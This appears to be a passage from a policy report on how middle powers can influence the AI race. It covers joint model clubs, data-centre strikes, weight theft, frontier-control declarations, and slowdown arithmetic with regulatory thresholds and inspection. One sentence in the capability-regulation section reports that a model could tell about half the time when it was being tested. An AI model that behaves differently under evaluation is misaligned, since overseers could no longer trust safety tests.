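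Brookings proposes a narrower club that would focus on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other places where buyers care who controls the system. Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings admits that the most likely European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. It suggests that governments commit part of their existing purchasing budgets, since EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year.

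Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wants allied democracies to build frontier models together. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, according to Tom Reed's write-up of an interview with him. That is $125 billion a year, a little less than the average for the five American companies in the table, so a group of countries spending that much would no longer be a small developer.

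Still, the club might not make the leaders hurry much. In the earlier calculation from Gan's contest formula, a third developer added little to the pressure on two evenly matched leaders, even after it caught up. The club could affect the leaders more by buying scarce chips. At the price South Korea expects to pay, $125 billion would buy about 430,000 chips a year.

The club's members would first have to keep cooperating, and Europe's record on joint projects is mixed. Airbus succeeded with a single company responsible for delivery and customers who had placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a shared European cloud, had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American providers. EU members still argue over which country will host the computers and whose company will lead.

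Washington might also object. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined. The draft says members cannot belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but Brookings notes the wording could cover an independent club of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

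### Trading for access

A middle power can also give a leading AI power reasons not to cut it off. Forethought, a research group, argues that the United States needs its allies' help to beat China, so allies should offer that help in return for continued access to frontier AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also lists aligning with one superpower as one of its four strategies. An aligned country gets cheaper and more reliable access and avoids the cost of building everything itself, but it has few alternatives if its patron changes its mind.

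A middle power's leverage probably depends less on its AI models than on what it supplies. Europe, Japan and South Korea make lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), chipmaking materials and advanced memory that American companies need. An American company could do without a Korean chatbot much more easily than without Korean memory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that controlling a critical part of the supply chain would help a country in almost any future. They cite Taiwan, whose investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s paid off.

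Brookings agrees that the dependence is mutual but warns against using it to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation these countries want to avoid. But a supplier may not need to make threats, because Washington already has a reason to be careful if it knows that cutting off an ally would put its own chip supply at risk.

How much Washington would want to share depends on what AI turns out to be good for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a world in which AI mainly boosts military power from one in which it mainly boosts the economy. In the military case, a great power can keep its best systems to itself. In the economic case, it benefits from its lead only if AI spreads through the economy, and preferably to allies too, so access should be easier to buy.

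A middle power could change the contest between the United States and China more by aligning with one of them than by building its own model. If allied chips and electricity lengthened the American lead, American developers would have more time for safety tests. But China would have more reason to consider sabotage, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, a hostile follower may gamble if its technology is still good enough to win.

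A middle power with no frontier model could also slow both leaders. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht suggests that countries left behind might restrict exports of the chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML, or regulate AI heavily enough to reduce its revenue. He regards the export controls as a desperation move because they might not be in the economic interest of the Netherlands or the EU.

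### Using AI well instead of building it

*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that countries such as Britain and Canada should stop trying to match the superpowers' models and concentrate on using AI. For most purposes, from farming to shipbuilding, a model close to the frontier is good enough. Suppose one country's model raises a firm's output by 12 percent but only a fifth of firms use it, while another's raises output by 10 percent and half of firms use it. If all the firms are the same size, total output rises by 2.4 percent in the first country and 5 percent in the second.

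RUSI allows for exceptions in some military work. Cyber defence may be another exception, because a hospital protected by a slightly older model could be vulnerable to an attacker using a newer one. A country that relies on foreign models for everything is also badly exposed to a cut-off like the one in June, so this strategy works best alongside some guarantee of access.

Deployment affects the leaders mainly through their revenue. British and Canadian firms that buy American models help pay for the next round of American development, and the leaders earn less when those firms use open weights instead.

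### The four Carnegie scenarios

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the speed of frontier progress and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. They use these two variables to define four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and the leaders are far ahead of everyone else. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, partly because it has learned to prevent distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips and quickly pulls further ahead of China. It then has the means and the motive to restrict access to the best systems, and the world divides into countries that have advanced AI and countries that don't. For some middle powers, the best protection may be a place in the supply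 chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

The table lists what each combination of the two variables would mean for a country that owned a near-frontier model. The last column is an inference from those variables, not a summary of Carnegie's advice.

| Progress | Gap between the best and cheap models | Value of owning a near-frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large (Chokepoint World) | Very high, but few countries could build one, and success might alarm a leader |
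| Fast | Small | Low and short-lived, since a new free model soon replaces it |
| Slow | Large | High, because the country has time to catch up and the model stays useful |
| Slow | Small | Low, since a similar model is cheap and adoption matters more |

A national model therefore looks like the best investment when progress is slow and the gap is large. The present situation is closer to fast progress with a small or moderate gap. The gap in capability could widen even if followers stay the same number of months behind, because the same lag means a larger gap when progress speeds up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that the speed of progress and the size of the gap are not fully independent.

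In Chokepoint World, a middle power's model would probably be too weak to affect the contest between the United States and China. If the gap were small, several countries could have similar models, and one more would hardly matter.

### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres. Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and that one landing nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The attacks damaged the buildings, interrupted their power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage.

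Amazon divides its Emirati network into three zones so that the network can survive the loss of one, but the attack disabled two. Several large Emirati banks reported disruption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

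In September, the Emirati and Bahraini sites were still offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report. It also says OpenAI had not signed a lease for a vast data-centre complex planned in Abu Dhabi, although officials had announced the company as the first tenant. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards and state-linked media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) cites no other source for this.

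These attacks are good evidence that hosting another country's computers can make a country a target. They are much weaker evidence that states will attack AI projects to stop a breakthrough, as advocates of deterrence by sabotage expect. Iran was already at war with the United States, and it attacked cloud services used by banks and delivery companies.

A national AI project could suffer more from such an attack than Amazon did. AP reports that the disruption was localised, and Amazon could advise customers to move their work to its other regions. If South Korea put all 10,000 of its planned chips in one building, a single strike could stop the whole project. Splitting them between sites, or arranging to use an ally's computers in an emergency, would reduce the danger but complicate training.

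### Weights worth stealing

A middle power's laboratory may also be easier to steal from than a leader's. Brundage points out that even the leading developers are years from keeping out the best state hackers, and a smaller developer with less to spend on security is probably further behind.

How much a thief would gain from stealing a model depends on which models are already public. If a national model is nine months behind the frontier and the best open model is six months behind, a foreign government has little reason to steal the national one, though it might want the training data or methods. A successful club would be a more attractive target. If its model were level with the best American one and China were six months behind, China could catch up with the United States by stealing it.

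Hosting a leader's best model could be riskier than building a mediocre one. Suppose each data centre that holds a copy of the weights has a 3 percent chance of having them stolen in a given year. With six independent sites, the chance of at least one theft a year is about 17 percent. An American government worried about theft might insist on controlling security at the foreign sites, which would leave the host with less of the independence it wanted.

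### The call for joint controls

Middle powers can also press for rules that would bind everyone. On 21 September 2026, leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an initiative of Finland and Norway. The other signatories included Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

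The statement asks for three things:

- Companies should test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The world leaders' call for oversight of frontier AI is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It also does not ask for a slowdown. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to enikos.gr. But he was willing to leave its form open so that nobody would reject it merely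 for being part of the UN.

The United States and China did not sign the statement. Neither did Britain, France, Japan or South Korea, which are among the middle powers that develop the most AI themselves. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls the statement "just a call to action", but says it may be a sign that middle powers are learning to coordinate.

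Some of the missing countries joined the next effort, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which cites the September statement. Britain, France and Japan were among the nine states that signed it on 9 November. The companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not sign, nor did the American, Chinese or South Korean governments.

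The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models "within their control", including during training. This could be a substantial change for Mistral, which the Future of Life Institute found in July had published no safety framework. The shutdown promise does not help with open weights that others have already downloaded. The declaration acknowledges the danger that users will remove safeguards, but it is also meant to preserve the benefits of open models and does not say when a developer should keep weights private.

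Neither document limits the race between the United States and China. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that both countries put national advantage ahead of cooperation, so other countries should prepare to push for coordination after an AI-driven crisis. Middle powers could help by having standards and inspectors ready by then. The United States and China might also accept inspectors from third countries more readily than each other's.

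### Are they too dependent to matter?

Some analysts doubt that any of these strategies gives middle powers much influence. Matan Chorev of RAND says in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that no emerging power has the combination of chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy needed to develop frontier AI. He expects the gap between these countries and the great powers to grow. oiip argues that no state outside the United States and China can secure independent access to every part of the supply chain, however much it spends, so other states can only choose how to manage their dependence.

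This case is strong against a single country that hopes to compete at the frontier. It is weaker against countries that want to influence what the leaders do, because Chorev also expects the great powers to keep depending on outsiders for key resources and markets. The Netherlands could disrupt American and Chinese AI development without owning a frontier model, although it would do itself serious harm.

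The leaders' advantage could also shrink. Chatham House argues in another paper that defence spending and fear of dependence may produce a more fragmented industry with more competitive developers. If investors lose faith in heavy spending on frontier AI, customers may turn to cheaper models that are good enough. Chatham House also expects Washington and Beijing to protect their own companies' markets, so a middle power with a successful developer could face trade pressure even if its models never came close to overtaking American or Chinese ones.

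A country that depends on foreign AI can still be drawn into other states' conflicts. Bahrain had little influence over American AI development, but Iran said an Amazon data centre there was a target because of the American military work done at the site.

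## Can the leaders slow down if smaller developers do not?

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted time to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Dario Amodei called the delay "very substantial". He said the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, six weeks could use up most of a two-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers. A leader that wants to slow down therefore has to worry about the other leaders first. If the leaders agree to slow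 down together, followers limit how long the slowdown can last.

### What the 2026 proposals ask

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI does the research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The letter binds nobody, since employees signed it as individuals. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 later.

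The letter gives the holdout problem as its reason for involving governments, since each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The letter has no separate rule for developers that are behind, but people at some of them signed it, including staff at the start-ups Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories. Willison (2026) also lists Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence as a signatory.

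In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Only the first step was binding, initially on Anthropic alone, though OpenAI soon promised to admit evaluators too.

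Amodei's main proposal for Chinese developers is to slow them down whether or not they agree. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict their access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protect models from theft, and counter unauthorised distillation.

The White House Accord, signed later that month, calls for companies to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), but only the six signatories made the voluntary commitment. It places no obligations on followers that have not signed, and it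 would not limit how fast they could develop if they joined.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a worked example from the AI Futures Project's 2026 plan, in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each of three frontier companies and the government caps it. The project judges that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the plan also outlines how the threat of sabotaging data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. That threat seems less suited to a small developer in an allied country, because Washington would hardly want to attack an ally.

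By November Amodei wanted legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems building their own successors, and the general pace of progress. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop a better one. Amodei still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would instead ban "superintelligent" AI permanently.

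Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Freedom Bunker reports that the rule applies to new models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that definition, a developer six months behind the leaders would never have to wait, because its models would not advance the frontier.

### How long a lead lasts

If the leaders agree to slow down and a follower six months behind does not, the follower will catch up. If it then keeps going, the frontier moves at the follower's speed, and the leaders must either fall behind or speed up again. The slowdown therefore lasts only until the follower catches up, unless someone binds the follower to the same rule or slows it in some other way.

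If capability is measured in months of full-speed progress, a follower going at full speed catches up with the leaders after *L*/(1 − *v*) months, where *L* is its initial lag and *v* is the leaders' speed as a fraction of full speed. For example, a follower six months behind catches up in twelve months if the leaders go at half speed.

| Leaders' speed | Follower draws level after | Leaders' progress by then | Extra time gained |
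|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | None | 6 months |
| Half | 12 months | 6 months' worth | 6 months |
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 18 months' worth | 6 months |

The last column shows how much longer the progress took than it would have at full speed. This extra time always equals the lag. The leaders can use up their lead quickly or slowly, but a six-month lead gives them at most six months of extra time for safety work.

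Amodei's proposed waiting period would also use up some of the leaders' lead. If each 90-day wait set them back by the full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime.

A follower that catches up with the leaders is also less of a concern than one that overtakes them. By the time it catches up, the leaders have had months to study that level of capability, and they could share what they learned about safety. Slowing down becomes pointless for the leaders only if the follower goes on to develop capabilities that nobody has studied.

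### If the follower depended on the leaders

The calculation assumes the follower's pace doesn't change, which is doubtful if it learns from the leaders' models and research. In Gan's earlier model, such a follower slows down as the gap shrinks. The table applies that model to both a slowdown and a complete halt. It assumes the follower starts six months behind and initially keeps pace with the leaders.

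| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from the leaders | Draws level if they stop | Draws level if they go at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| 25% | 7 months | 17 months |
| 50% | 8 months | Never quite |
| 80% | 12 months | Never |

In the last row, the follower by itself would progress at only a fifth of full speed, so it can't overtake even leaders going at half speed. The gap shrinks from six months of full-speed progress to 2.25 months and then stays there. Leaders at half speed take twice as long to make that much progress, so the lag in time falls only from 6 months to 4.5.

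If the leaders stop completely, this follower eventually catches up. It then has no one left to copy, and the frontier advances at a fifth of its former speed. A slowdown by the leaders could therefore slow the whole field even if the follower refuses to take part.

However, customers and researchers frustrated by the leaders' slower pace might move to the follower and speed it up. The follower could also keep learning from models the leaders had already released, so a halt might not reduce copying as quickly as in the model. Nobody has measured how much of any real follower's progress comes from the leaders.

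If the dependence is large, restricting what followers can copy would let the leaders slow down for longer. In the 50 percent case, stopping all copying would leave the follower at half speed, so the gap would stay the same if the leaders also moved at half speed. This is presumably part of the appeal of a crackdown on distillation. Willison records that Anthropic called for one last summer while saying that it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

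Measures of this kind also make it harder to persuade the follower to join. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook", while the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Donald Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". An agreement that kept China behind while export controls continued would offer Beijing little. To win China's consent, a leader would probably have to offer access to chips or shared research, which would shorten its lead if the agreement failed.

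### What one laboratory can achieve alone

Gan calculates how much good a single laboratory does by slowing down. In his model, three equal laboratories each spend 50 percent of their compute on improving models, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. One laboratory then cuts its share, and the other two adjust in their own interest.

| Restrained laboratory's share of compute | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the rule bound all three | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
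|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Even a laboratory that almost stops improving its models achieves barely a quarter of what a common rule would. Its rivals slow somewhat in these examples, but they would not always do so. When one of *N* laboratories slows slightly, the others slow only if the commercial prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the rest of each laboratory's business, which is 3 times for three laboratories and 8 times for four. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up if they can. Gan's prize is three times the rest of the business, so with four equal laboratories the others would not slow in response to a small cut. They could not speed up either, because in his results four laboratories already race as fast as they can.

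In the reverse case, the leaders hold back while one small developer races. Gan does not report this case, but his figures allow a rough estimate. If two of the three laboratories kept to 0.06 percent and the third stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 39 percent, assuming the holdout is as dangerous as a leader. If its work were only a tenth as dangerous, the chance would be about 8 percent, not much worse than if everyone had joined. Whether the leaders can tolerate a holdout therefore depends on how dangerous its own systems are.

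Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, but one of his results suggests what American leaders could gain by slowing down before Chinese developers caught up. In the model, a common rule that may delay very powerful AI by no more than twelve months can, at best, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Twelve months is the top of Amodei's range for the American lead over China. The 75 percent figure is an assumption, so the comparison shows only that it could be worth using a lead of this length to slow down, even if no rule bound the followers.

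The White House Accord achieves less in the model because it does not regulate the speed of development. If its audits persuaded every laboratory to raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the laboratories would use all the rest to improve their AI models. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if they made the same safety effort and kept to a common pace.

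Companies may be unable to agree on such a pace by themselves, because competitors that agree to develop more slowly could be breaking competition law. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

### Where the laws draw the line

Existing laws do not set a common pace for AI development. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI wrote that coordinated efforts by the laboratories were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe, according to the New York State Assembly (2026). But these laws already specify which developers must publish a safety plan, and any speed limit would also have to specify which developers it covers.

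| Law | Where the line falls | Who could fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Developers of very efficient models |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million | Most small developers, by one test or both |
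| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Much the same developers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million | Well-funded laboratories with few customers |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored nearly as well as GPT-5, but its training used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European compute threshold and far below California's. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, so Moonshot could not be sure of avoiding the EU's rules for such models. California places lighter duties, including reporting serious safety incidents, on developers above its compute threshold but below its revenue threshold.

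Revenue can be a misleading guide to a developer's AI capability. Safe Superintelligence has billions of dollars in funding but no product on sale, so its first model could lead the world while the company remained below the $500 million revenue threshold. A government-funded national project might stay below it indefinitely. Alibaba earns far more than the threshold whatever the quality of its models.

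A fixed compute threshold also becomes easier to stay under as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a leader needs 10²⁶ operations to reach some dangerous capability, and the requirement falls ninefold each year, the central estimate used earlier. A follower eight months later needs about 2.3 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold but above the European one. After two years, a follower would need only 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is below both. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, partly addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

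### Should small firms be exempt?

Most small AI companies could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried, and complying with a safety law takes a larger share of their revenue than it does for large companies. If assessments, audits and lawyers cost $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 10 percent for one earning $50 million. Exempting small companies spares them this burden and lets regulators concentrate on the few developers that matter most.

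Exempting small firms is one answer to the charge that safety rules protect incumbents. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, argues that rules written for laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories shape the rules and then shut others out, Freedom Bunker reports. He also asks who would oversee officials with the power to switch off an AI system. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would benefit if a law slowed its rivals. But the charge is weaker against a law that exempts small firms, unless those firms expect to outgrow the exemption or fear that a later law will remove it.

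An exemption for small developers is harder to defend when a law limits the speed of AI development than when it requires safety plans. If a small developer doesn't have to publish a safety plan, the public loses some information about a model that is probably behind the frontier. But if it doesn't have to slow down, the leaders' restraint can last only until it catches up. Exempting more developers better answers the complaint that regulation favours incumbents, but it also leaves more developers free to catch up.

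Regulating by capability would avoid much of this. A developer would take on duties when its model could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack without help, regardless of the developer's revenue or spending. Small firms making harmless products would have no duties, but a follower that reached such a capability with less compute would still have them.

Capability is harder to measure than revenue, however, and nobody knows it for certain before training. Models may also behave differently when tested. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. The most workable arrangement is probably to require testing from every developer above a low compute threshold, then use the results to decide who must do more. Developers just above the threshold would pay for some testing, but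 would face the full cost of compliance only if their models proved dangerous.

According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents his principles as a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state ones. The various state rules would therefore remain in force alongside a national limit on the pace of development. None of those state rules would reach a developer that trained abroad, published its weights and had no business in the United States.

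### What inspectors could find

Embedded evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promises, including during training, but only at companies that let them in. They are well suited to a handful of leaders, but thirty small labs would need thirty teams, and a team Google can afford might be a heavy expense for a lab of fifty people.

A developer that does not want inspectors is much harder to find if it operates at small scale. The table shows how many chips a training run would need to finish in 100 days. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training, and draws 2 kilowatts including cooling.

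| Size of training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, as estimated (5.8 × 10²⁴ operations) | 1,700 | 3 megawatts |
| EU line (10²⁵) | 2,900 | 6 megawatts |
| California line (10²⁶) | 29,000 | 58 megawatts |

A site drawing three megawatts looks like any other small data centre, so satellites would be little help. Inspectors would do better with records of chip sales and what cloud companies know about their customers. Neither would reliably reveal smuggled chips or a cluster that a friendly government had hidden. Further training of an open model is even harder to find, because it can take far fewer chips than training one from scratch.

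Some evidence of what followers are doing comes out by itself. A commercial follower has to sell its models, so anyone can test them after release. A leader can look for signs of distillation in its own records, such as thousands of accounts asking similar questions. Whistleblowers can report a secret project of any size. But a follower that keeps its best model private and trains it without the leaders' help leaves outsiders little evidence, and suspicion of such projects could end an agreement even if no such project existed.

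How much this matters depends on how long the leaders want to slow down. A hidden cluster of 1,700 chips has about a sixtieth of the compute of a leader with 100,000 similar chips. At the central estimate, the cluster would need about 22 months to match what the leader can train today, and probably longer if the slowdown also meant fewer new algorithms to copy. Large-scale automation of AI research, the main concern in the July letter, would also need many more chips than a single training run of this size. Inspectors who could find only large clusters might therefore be good enough for a one-year slowdown, but not for a five-year one.
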